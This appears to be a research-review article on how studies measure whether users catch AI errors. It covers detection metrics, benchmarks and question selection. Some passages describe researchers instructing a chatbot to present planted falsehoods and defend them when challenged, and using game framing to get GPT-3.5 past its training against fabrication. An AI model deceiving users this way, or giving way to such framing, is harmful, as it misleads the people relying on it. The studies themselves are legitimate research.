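# Adversarial question selection in studies of whether users detect AI errors

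## What it means for a user to detect an AI error

Adversarial question selection means choosing questions for a study because researchers know or expect that an AI model will answer them wrongly. Researchers use it to study whether users notice when an AI system gives them a false answer. The systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and reply to questions in ordinary prose. Their false replies can be hard to spot. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) note in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of the experiments, that wrong replies can be as fluent and confident as right ones.

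Studies differ on what counts as catching such an error. Published work treats at least four participant behaviors as evidence of detection, and these can yield very different detection rates for the same experiment.

### The usual study

Participants, typically recruited online, see a series of questions that have settled answers, along with a model's answer to each question. They may accept the model's answer, reject it, check it against another source or replace it with their own. The researchers then score both the model and the participant against a reference answer, which is the answer they treat as correct.

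In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a typical experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and saw a response to each from a fictitious LLM named Theta, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The researchers had prepared a right and a wrong response to every question and randomly chose which one each participant saw. This is assigned correctness, a design in which the researchers, not the model, determine whether a participant sees an error on a given question. Some responses came with an explanation or with links to sources. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the internet themselves, and they did not learn during the task whether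 any answer was right. For each question, the researchers recorded whether the participant's final answer matched Theta's and whether it was correct, along with the participant's confidence, time on the task, clicks on sources and any follow-up question they wanted to ask Theta.

Other studies vary this design. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 participants six four-option questions, let them consult any website or any other chatbot, and used a browser extension to log the pages they opened. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) first collected people's own answers to 30 reasoning questions, then had an adviser discuss five of the questions with them and invited them to revise their answers. In the film-question experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't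 know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), participants could also decline to answer.

In some studies, participants only judge whether a response is correct and do not decide whether to accept or submit it. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) showed 96 crowd workers ten questions with ready-made responses and asked them to rate each response's factual correctness on a four-point scale. The researchers had planted errors in some of the responses.

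### Four outcomes that pass for detection

A person who sees a wrong answer may judge it wrong, decline to follow it, look it up, or end up with the right answer. Blanchard and colleagues similarly distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking, verification is the act of checking, which can fail, and reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision. In their table of 18 studies, they mark all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification and only two as examining skepticism. Much of what researchers believe about whether people notice errors is therefore inferred from what people did next.

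That inference can go wrong in either direction. People sometimes doubt an answer and submit it anyway. When Theta gave a wrong answer with neither explanation nor sources, 78.2% of participants submitted it, and 65.3% wrote a follow-up question when they could have ticked a box to say they were satisfied. These figures total 143.5%, so at least 43.5% of participants must have done both. A follow-up question is only a partial sign of doubt, because 71.4% of participants also wrote one when Theta gave a right answer without explanation or sources, which suggests that many simply wanted to know more. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide clearer cases in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They inserted false statements into an LLM's replies while 77 people worked on quizzes, summaries and travel plans. Blanchard and colleagues report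 that the most reliant users' habits included accepting the false material despite hesitation.

Some researchers therefore include both judgement and action in their definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, discusses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. If a study records only whether participants followed incorrect advice, researchers cannot distinguish those who missed the error from those who noticed it but followed the advice anyway.

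Rejection is just as ambiguous, because some participants reject a wrong answer without having found the error. In the exit questionnaire of the Theta experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had submitted a different answer from Theta's when it gave no explanation, and 29 said the same about missing sources. People who follow such a rule reject unsupported answers whether they are true or false. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues found that participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong.

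Whether rejecting a wrong answer leads to the right one depends partly on how many options the question has. With two options, anyone who rejects the wrong answer must choose the right one, so in the Theta experiment 78.2% followed the bare wrong answers and the remaining 21.8% were correct. Yazan and colleagues' questions had four options. One of them asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The reference answer was Colombia, the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, and the other two options were also wrong. A participant who is sure that Venezuela is wrong but has no other knowledge will pick Colombia one time in three. This person resists the error every time if resistance is measured by agreement with the chatbot, but only a third of the time if it is measured by accuracy.

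Looking an answer up, the most visible sign of care, is also a poor measure of error detection. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one of the sources provided ended with the right answer 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who opened none. The sources were mostly accurate, so many people opened a page that could have corrected them and still submitted the error. The gap may also overstate the effect of opening sources, since the people who did so may have been more careful to begin with. In Yazan and colleagues' data, when the chatbot was wrong, the number of pages participants visited did not significantly predict whether they rejected its answer or got the question right. Visits to other AI sources, such as a second chatbot, predicted accuracy across all questions and on those where the chatbot was right, but visits to ordinary web pages predicted it in neither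 case. Checking looked more like a personal habit than a response to suspicion, since 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened them for none.

A participant may also end with the right answer because they knew it all along. Studies that collect an answer before showing the AI's can separate this case out, and they have their own measures. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use the switch fraction, which is the number of times a participant changed their answer to match the AI's, divided by the number of times the two disagreed at the start. For numerical answers, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers use the "weight of advice", which measures how far a person moves towards the AI's figure. Neither measure takes account of whether the AI was right. Relative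 self-reliance does, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) employs it alongside a matching measure for good advice. It covers only the cases in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong:

relative self-reliance = times the participant kept the right answer ÷ (times they kept it + times they gave it up for the AI's wrong one)

Relative self-reliance counts only the questions a participant first answered correctly, so it can be high even when the participant misses most of the AI's errors. Suppose a participant sees 20 wrong AI answers to two-option questions, had first answered five of the questions correctly, and kept four of those answers. On the other 15, the participant started with the same wrong answer as the AI and noticed nothing. Relative self-reliance is 80%, although the participant resisted only four of the 20 errors. The measure shows how well people defend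 what they know, but the worry about chatbots is largely about questions people don't know the answer to.

Asking users for a direct verdict on each answer avoids most of these problems but has others. Łajewska and colleagues' ratings are averages on a scale, so a researcher would have to pick a cut-off before calculating a rate of errors caught. Their result is also uncertain, because the paper's text reports no statistically significant effect of planted errors on the workers' ratings, but its table of results gives p = 0.014 for the effect on rated factual correctness, below the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set. Asking for a verdict may also make people more wary than they are in ordinary use.

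### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a participant judges each of 100 AI answers right or wrong, and 20 of the answers are wrong. The participant flags 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones as wrong.

| | Participant flags it as wrong | Participant lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| AI answer is right | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

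The error share is the proportion of the AI's answers that are wrong. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, the error share is 20%. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the participant judges to be wrong. A participant who judges 12 of those 20 to be wrong has a detection rate of 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the participant judges to be wrong. If the same participant judges 8 of the 80 correct answers to be wrong, the false alarm rate is 10%. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, combines the detection and false alarm rates to measure a person's ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones separately from their general tendency to judge answers wrong.

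Overreliance means accepting or acting on a wrong AI answer. If this participant acts on every answer they let pass and on none they flag, overreliance is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and detection and overreliance add up to 100%. The sum exceeds 100% if people also act on answers they flag.

Overall accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The participant was right about 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 72 of the 80 right ones, for an accuracy of 84%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80% with a detection rate of zero. Someone who flagged only four answers, all of them wrong, would also score 84%, but would catch 20% of the errors instead of 60%.

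The reason is that overall accuracy mixes the two rates in proportions that the error share sets. With *e* for the error share, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false alarm rate,

overall accuracy = *e* × *D* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *F*)

while accepting everything yields 1 − *e*. Keep the first participant's rates at 60% and 10% and change only the supply of errors. If half the answers are wrong, the participant scores 75% and the person who accepts everything scores 50%. If one answer in twenty is wrong, the participant scores 88.5% and blind acceptance scores 95%. At any error share below one in seven, this participant's scrutiny lowers the number of correct verdicts, because the false alarms outnumber the errors caught. The scrutiny may still be worth having, since a missed error about a drug dose can cost far more than a needless second look. But a study that reports only overall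 accuracy, or only the accuracy of people's final answers, leaves a reader unable to work out how many errors anyone noticed.

### The shortage of wrong answers

A detection rate is calculated only from wrong answers, which are a minority in much ordinary use. Correct answers, however many a study collects, count toward the false alarm rate and don't affect the detection rate.

Before the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT on questions that the researchers had based partly on real users' requests. Over 48 tasks, ChatGPT's first response was right 34 times and wrong 13 times, and once it gave no answer. The participants' final answers agreed with the wrong response in 9 of the 13 cases and differed from it in 4 (31%). An hour with each participant thus produced only 13 chances to resist an error, and the 95% confidence interval for the 31% runs from about 13%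 to about 58%, even on the generous assumption that the cases are independent. Kim and colleagues rightly offered these numbers as context only.

In the Theta experiment, 308 people answered eight questions each. Half of the AI's answers were wrong by design, so participants encountered a wrong answer 1,232 times in total. If one in twenty had been wrong, each person would have needed to answer 80 questions to reach the same total.

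Researchers therefore raise the share of answers that contain errors. They can write the errors themselves, or they can look for questions that the model gets wrong on its own, which is called adversarial question selection. Both methods give participants answers, and often questions, that differ from those they would normally see. This raises a problem of external validity, which is the extent to which a study's result holds for other questions, people, systems and settings. For example, a detection rate of 30% on hard trivia generalizes to everyday questions if people would also catch about 30% of the errors in answers to those questions.

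In the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues wanted questions that most people could not answer from memory, so they kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. When Theta gave a bare answer, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong (78.2%) than when it was right (67.2%). On these questions, the false answers were apparently more plausible than the correct ones. Kim and colleagues attributed the higher agreement with wrong answers to their choice of questions, and they acknowledged that the questions' difficulty might limit how far the results generalise.

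## Choosing questions the model gets wrong, and other ways to produce errors

Adversarial question selection means choosing questions that a model gets wrong. The word "adversarial" comes from machine learning, where researchers search for inputs that make a model fail. The target is the model, although the participants have to deal with its wrong answers. Kim and colleagues chose questions that people got wrong, which is easy to confuse with adversarial selection but is a different method.

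Whether question selection is adversarial depends on why the researchers chose the question, not on who writes the wrong answer, which participants see it or how hard the question is for people. Researchers decide these separately, and many studies combine several methods. To judge external validity, a reader needs to know who produced the error and whether a model would ordinarily make it on that question.

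| How researchers obtain wrong answers | Who produces the error | Would the question ordinarily cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions on a model and keep the failures | The model | Yes for the model tested, though perhaps not every time |
| Write questions from a theory of where models fail | The model, if the theory holds | Often, but the rate varies by question |
| Borrow a benchmark built against an earlier model | The current model, where it still fails | It did for the earlier model; the current one needs a fresh test |
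| Keep only datasets on which models score low | The model | For some questions in the dataset and not for others |
| Plant errors | The researchers, or a model on their instructions | Usually not |
| Choose questions that people cannot answer | Depends on the rest of the design | Unknown, since the choice concerns people |

Assigned correctness is not in the table because it distributes errors among participants rather than producing them. Researchers can randomly assign right and wrong answers regardless of how the wrong ones were produced.

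### Testing questions on a model and keeping the failures

In the most direct method, researchers collect questions with reference answers, put each question to the model, score the replies and keep the questions it got wrong. They can then show participants the saved wrong replies, which guarantees that participants see an error, or have the model answer again during the study. A new reply may be right, because chatbots usually generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time.

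A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, so the selection rule affects how often the model errs on the selected questions. Suppose a model gets a question wrong a quarter of the time and the researchers ask it four times. If they keep every question that draws at least one wrong answer, this one has a 68% chance of entering the study (1 − 0.75⁴), so the study can include many questions that the model usually answers correctly. If they require four wrong answers, its chance falls to 0.4% (0.25⁴), while a question that the model gets wrong 90% of the time still has a 66% chance (0.9⁴).

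### Benchmarks built against earlier models

Researchers can avoid this work by taking questions from a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. Some benchmarks already favor questions that models get wrong, because their creators tested the questions on the models available at the time and selected for failures.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) built TruthfulQA to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions, which they may learn from human writing. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and removed most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 that they expected people and models to get wrong, but did not test these on GPT-3. These untested questions make up a little under half of the benchmark's 817. The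 best model they evaluated truthfully answered 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. The question writers saw replies to each draft from four OpenAI models and could keep the draft only if at least one reply was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped any question where the two answers did not match.

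TruthfulQA and SimpleQA are hard for different reasons, so a low detection rate could have a different cause on each. TruthfulQA's questions tend to have a popular wrong answer, so participants may share the model's misconception. SimpleQA's questions mostly concern obscure facts, about which participants are unlikely to have any belief.

A borrowed benchmark also records failures by models that participants may no longer use. When Yazan and colleagues planned their experiment, they wanted to take all their questions from Search Arena, a platform introduced in 2025 on which users compare answers from two LLMs that can search the web. They looked for questions on which both answers were labeled "bad", but found that current models answered most of them correctly. Showing participants live answers to those questions would have produced few errors.

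Keeping only the datasets on which models score low is a coarser form of selection. If a model answers 40% of one dataset correctly and 95% of another, a researcher who draws 100 random questions from each can expect 60 errors from the first and five from the second. Because the researcher selects datasets rather than individual failures, the sample also includes similar questions that the model answers correctly. Researchers can use these to measure a false alarm rate, which they cannot do with a set made up entirely of failures. But the dataset was still chosen because the model often fails on it, so the detection rate applies to the subjects and question styles found in low-scoring datasets.

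### Writing questions from a theory of where models fail

Yazan and colleagues gave up on their original plan but kept one Search Arena question, which asked what global investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025. No firm had done so. Chatbots occasionally said this, but they more often named a firm, because the web contained several close matches, such as similar investments in other years or for other amounts. The researchers inferred that models struggle when sources conflict or when each source meets only some of a question's conditions, and they wrote their other five questions to exploit that weakness.

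One question asks when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. According to the researchers, Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000 without calling it a basic human right, and France recognised it as one in 2009. A chatbot that misses this distinction answers 2000. Another question asks which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The reference answer is the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late nineteenth century, and the wrong answer is the *Anopheles* mosquito.

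The theory predicted failure better for some questions than for others. Of the six questions, chatbots did worst on the internet question but usually got the man-eater question right. Participants therefore saw some errors that a user asking the same question would probably get, and at least one that a user would get only occasionally.

The researchers sampled GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with web search on until they had a right and a wrong answer to each question. They chose the most common misleading answer in search results as the wrong one, and trimmed a few words and links so that the two answers had a similar structure. So although the model produced the errors, the researchers chose which ones participants would see. Each participant saw three right and three wrong answers, and chance determined which questions got the wrong ones. The experiment therefore combined adversarial question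 selection with assigned correctness.

Participants also received either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. All of them could check answers elsewhere, but their odds of ending with the right answer were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Based on the regression for wrong answers, a typical participant with the neutral chatbot had an estimated chance of roughly 35% of agreeing with a wrong answer to a typical question (95% confidence interval about 20% to 55%). People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Those who rated themselves as more familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong.

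Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the warm style increased agreement with wrong answers, roughly doubling the odds (p = 0.030). But its estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though not quite significant (p = 0.057), and its effect across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077). The experiment gives little reason to think that warmth makes people accept errors in particular, and it may instead make them agree more whether the answer is right or wrong.

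The choice of questions probably mattered more. In the regression predicting participants' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, the variance between questions was more than three times the variance between participants (3.46 against 1.04). There were only six questions, so a different six written from the same theory could have produced a noticeably different result.

### Planted errors

Researchers who plant errors can use ordinary tasks instead of questions that are difficult for the model. They can write the mistakes themselves or instruct a model to make them.

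*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* describes three such tasks. The 77 participants ranked 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and gathered information for a trip to Copenhagen. For the ranking task, the researchers altered an expert ranking and told a chatbot built on GPT-4 to present the altered version as correct. For the article, they gave the chatbot 11 altered facts, including a claim that sneezing flushes out cells, where the original said particulates. For the trip, they gave it 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. They also instructed the chatbot to defend any error a participant challenged.

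The researchers meant these errors to resemble hallucinations, outdated information and the effects of prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile text changes a model's behaviour. The tasks are ordinary uses of a chatbot, but the model gave these false answers because it was instructed to, and the study offers no evidence that it would otherwise have made the same mistakes. Instructing the model let the researchers know exactly which errors each participant faced, which is very hard to arrange when a model makes its own mistakes during an open-ended conversation.

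Users sometimes catch mistakes by noticing that a chatbot contradicts itself, and the instruction to defend every error removed this clue. In the small study that Kim and colleagues ran before their main experiment, one participant noticed that ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car model to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant asked about it over three more rounds and reached the right answer to the question. Without such contradictions, planted errors could be harder to detect than real ones. But a planted detail that is strange enough could be easier to detect, so the direction of the bias depends on the error.

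The scores from the three tasks also measure something other than detection. For the article and the trip, overreliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text, so someone who left out an altered fact to save space received the same credit as someone who spotted it. For the ranking task, overreliance was the difference between a participant's scores with and without the chatbot, rescaled using the lowest and highest differences in the sample. A score of 0.5 shows where a participant stood relative to the others, but not how many errors they noticed.

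These scores work better for comparing people who faced the same errors, as the researchers intended. On the trip task, the most reliant participants usually copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. The least reliant did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they pasted.

### Questions that people get wrong

Kim and colleagues began with 32 two-option questions based on facts in two National Geographic Kids books. They piloted the questions on 50 people, who answered from memory, and applied a cut-off of 50% accuracy, which left 12 questions.

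People who know nothing about a two-option question should get it right about half the time by guessing. An accuracy well below that suggests that many people hold a false belief. One question asks whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, and a person who knows about the platypus but has forgotten the echidna will confidently say yes. The cut-off did not cleanly separate such questions from ones where people were only guessing, because a question on which everyone guessed would still have had about a 44% chance of falling below half in a sample of 50. The final 12 may therefore include both kinds.

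Questions that mislead people can also mislead models, as Lin, Hilton and Evans reasoned when they built TruthfulQA. A study can therefore include questions that models get wrong, even if it did not choose them for that reason. Kim and colleagues did not choose questions because any model had failed them, so their study does not meet the definition of adversarial question selection.

For each question, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, so they didn't have to wait for a model to make a mistake. They reported that the replies resembled those ChatGPT gave when asked the question directly, and they made only minor edits. The wrong replies were still planted errors, because the researchers had supplied the conclusion that ChatGPT argued for.

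Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted the answer they were meant to support. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. A model that makes a mistake unprompted may also contradict itself, as ChatGPT did in the earlier small study. But a model made to argue for a given falsehood may do so more or less often, so the rate at which people catch these errors may not apply to unprompted ones.

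### Fixing the mix of right and wrong advice

Some researchers decide in advance how often the model's advice will be wrong, regardless of how often it would normally err. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 people to answer two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. For the LSAT questions, the researchers had generated both right and wrong advice and showed each about half the time.

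Bo and colleagues split the questions evenly between good and bad advice because they wanted to know how people react to each. About 100 participants in each condition answered two LSAT questions, so the even split gave about 100 responses to bad advice per condition. If GPT-4o had been wrong on one question in ten, there would have been about 20.

Assigning the advice at random also means that some participants see the right answer to a question while others see the wrong one, so the question alone cannot explain a difference in their reactions. If the wrong answers came only from questions that were hard for the model, comparing reactions to right and wrong answers would also mean comparing easy questions with hard ones.

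In the group that saw unmodified advice, participants whose first LSAT answer differed from the advice switched to the advised answer 66% of the time when the advice was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. With a short reminder to verify the information, these figures were 71% and 44%. The reminder raised the ratio between the two rates from 1.17 to 1.62, a barely statistically significant increase (p = 0.04), but did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar questions.

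The even split also affected participants' accuracy. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. Bo and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of how people perform with GPT-4o in practice, because they had set the quality of the advice. If the advice had been right nine times in ten, the same people would probably have improved much more.

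The jar task shows that researchers cannot always determine in advance which advice will be bad, because that can depend on the participant's first estimate. Bo and colleagues prepared five levels of advice for each jar, from very low to very high. For a jar of 403 chickpeas, advice of 300 would be bad for someone who had guessed 400 but helpful to someone who had guessed 100.

Other studies control the number of wrong answers more tightly. Yazan and colleagues gave every participant exactly three, and Kim and colleagues gave every participant four. Bo and colleagues instead drew the advice separately for each question, so about a quarter of their participants would have seen no wrong LSAT advice. That design can estimate a group's average reaction to errors, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular person is good at catching them.

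### TruthfulQA questions with made-to-order errors

The definition is hardest to apply when researchers use adversarially built questions but supply the errors themselves. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) began with the first 64 TruthfulQA questions that avoided polarising or obscure topics. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question and checked by hand that the answers were correct. They then told the model to rewrite each answer in two false versions, a minor hallucination with subtle fabrications and a major one with obvious fabrications. The prompts framed the task as a game to get around the model's training against making things up. They kept 54 questions after an automated check that the false versions really differed from the true one.

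One question asked what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The true answer was white, the minor hallucination was pale violet, and the major hallucination was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies guard this fact. Each of the 419 participants saw 18 questions, six with true answers, six with minor hallucinations and six with major ones, and rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. About half also saw a warning that responses might contain inaccurate information.

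| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | True answer | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| With warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers slightly and left those of true answers almost unchanged. Participants could tell the three kinds of answer apart on average, but the ratings depend heavily on the instructions to GPT-3.5. If the researchers had asked for subtler fabrications, participants would presumably have rated them more like true answers. Like the ratings that Łajewska and colleagues collected, these averages do not give a detection rate.

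Nahar and colleagues planted the errors by having a language model write false answers. They wanted true and false answers to the same questions, and their procedure required a correct answer to each question before they made the false ones. This was not adversarial question selection, since their reason for choosing the questions was not that they expected GPT-3.5 to get them wrong.

The errors also differed from the kind that TruthfulQA was designed to elicit. A model that repeats a common misconception about the sun would probably call it yellow, and many participants might accept that, but hardly anyone believes that the sun is violet or green. The study therefore shows how people rate invented errors of a chosen severity, and its ratings may not reliably predict how people would react to the mistakes that these questions tend to provoke.

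The questions' origin could still have affected how participants rated the true answers. Someone who believes that the sun is yellow may reject the correct statement that it is white, which would count as a false alarm. The high average ratings for true answers suggest that this did not happen often, but the average could hide a few questions on which it did. So even when every error in a study is planted, it helps to know how a borrowed question was created as well as why the researchers chose it.

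## Why researchers want questions the model fails

There are two main arguments for showing participants mostly wrong answers. First, errors are rare in ordinary use, which makes them expensive to study. Second, people who follow a usually reliable adviser are behaving sensibly, so their mistakes reveal little about their judgement unless the advice is generally bad. The first argument is sound, but it only supports showing more wrong answers, which researchers can do without choosing questions the model fails. The second comes closer to justifying adversarial question selection, but it works only if participants could have known that the advice was bad.

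### The cost of waiting for errors

Only wrong answers count towards a detection rate, and a good model answers most questions correctly. In a study with an ordinary mix of questions, participants therefore spend most of their time on answers that don't count. That time costs money, so researchers have a reason to include more questions the model gets wrong.

Suppose 9% of a model's answers are wrong and each participant judges six answers. Participants would see 0.54 errors on average (6 × 0.09), and 57% would see none (0.91⁶). Fewer than one in ten would see two or more, so the study could not compare how well individuals detect errors. To collect 1,000 judgements of wrong answers, the researchers would need about 11,000 judgements in total (1,000 ÷ 0.09).

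A thousand judgements of wrong answers is a reasonable target. If participants catch 30% of errors, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and the true margin is wider because judgements by the same person, or of the same answer, tend to be similar. The total number of judgements needed to reach that target is inversely proportional to the share of answers that are wrong, so it grows as models improve.

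| Error share | Errors met by the average participant (six answers) | Participants who meet none | Judgements needed to get 1,000 of wrong answers | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 2% | 2,000 | 334 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 26% | 5,000 | 834 |
| 9% | 0.54 | 57% | 11,111 | 1,852 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 89% | 50,000 | 8,334 |

Whether collecting 11,000 judgements is practical depends on the study. When Kim and colleagues watched people use ChatGPT, each participant completed about three tasks an hour. At that pace, 11,000 judgements would take about 3,700 hours. Short online questions are much cheaper. In their experiments on film questions, Marcoccia and colleagues paid a base rate of £0.30 for six questions, so 11,000 judgements from 1,852 participants would have cost about £560 before bonuses and fees. They recruited 3,132 people, about half of whom had access to an AI. If that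 AI had been wrong 9% of the time and everyone with access had looked at every answer, they would still have seen about 850 errors.

Establishing the correct answer to every question adds to the cost. If the model gets 9% of questions wrong, researchers would have to prepare and check about 67 questions to find six failures. That is manageable for film trivia but expensive for medical questions that need a specialist.

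Planted errors raise the share of wrong answers just as effectively as the model's own errors, so the cost argument does not favour either source. It also does not explain why a study would use an AI that is always or almost always wrong, because an even split of right and wrong answers already cuts the 11,000 judgements to 2,000. Kim and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues both used an even split.

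### When following the AI is sensible

The argument about judgement starts from the fact that relying on good advice is usually a good idea:

1. A person who follows an adviser that is right more often than they are will generally do better than by relying on themselves.
2. Following such an adviser is therefore sensible, even on the occasions when it turns out to be wrong.
3. So when a usually reliable AI misleads someone, the mistake does not show that they judged badly.
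4. Following an adviser that is usually wrong is not sensible.
5. So if people follow an AI that is usually wrong, they are judging badly.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because their AI was usually wrong, a fall in "I don't know" answers "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool".

The first three steps are persuasive, and they expose a weakness in the usual definition of overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* pairs overreliance with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and a participant overrides six right answers and one wrong one, ending with 85 right. This person accepted nine of the AI's ten errors, so their overreliance is 90%, yet they would have got 90 right by accepting every answer.

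Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction in published experiments. People working with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers find that most of the loss comes from accepting the AI's errors, which they call relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and call it excessive only if it is higher than that of a rational person with the same information. They also distinguish between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions.

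If an AI is always wrong, the best level of reliance on it is zero, but a study can't measure whether people can tell its good advice from bad, because it gives no good advice. Guo and colleagues measure the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. They divide each by the benefit a rational person could get from choosing between their own answer and the AI's case by case, compared with always using whichever source is better overall. If the AI is always wrong, this benefit is zero, so the calculation would require dividing by zero.

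Earlier researchers built experiments around tasks an AI would get wrong, but kept some good advice for comparison. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave business tasks to consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right solution than those without it. Consultants did better with GPT-4 on tasks that suited the model. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to research and compare products with either an LLM-based search tool or an ordinary search engine. The two groups chose about equally well when the LLM's information was reliable, but people relied too much on the LLM when it was wrong.

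### Five experiments with an AI that was almost always wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues wanted to know whether having an AI answer available makes people less willing to say "I don't know". They wrote six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They reasoned that online text seldom mentions such details, so a model trained largely on that text would tend to invent them. This is adversarial question selection based on a theory of where models fail. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash because it was easy to build into their survey, and they report that it was wrong almost every time.

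All participants answered the same six questions in their own words and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers randomly decided who had access to the AI. In Study 1a, with 314 people, participants could send each question to the live model, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. To rule out these failures as an explanation for the results, the researchers used saved answers in Study 1b, with 310 people, and in all the later studies. Participants who asked for advice on a question saw one of three answers saved from Study 1a, chosen at random.

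Studies 2, 3 and 4, each with 812 to 853 people, added financial incentives for some participants, who earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, the researchers repeated this rule beside every question, in case participants in Study 2 had forgotten it. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of only on request.

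| Study | Payment for accuracy | Withheld answers, without AI | Withheld answers, with AI | Correct answers, without AI | Correct answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
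| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every study, people with access to the AI almost stopped withholding answers. They also got fewer questions right. Across the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, 27.5% of answers were correct without the AI and 9.2% with it. In Study 2, unpaid participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

Payment helped a little. In Study 2, paid participants asked for the AI's answer 4.93 times out of six, compared with 5.44 times for unpaid ones, and the drop was larger in Study 3. Payment raised the accuracy of participants with the AI by five to seven percentage points, but they still did much worse than those without it. The researchers predicted that payment would lead people to withhold more answers and that access to the AI would weaken this effect, but they found no such weakening in any of the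 three studies.

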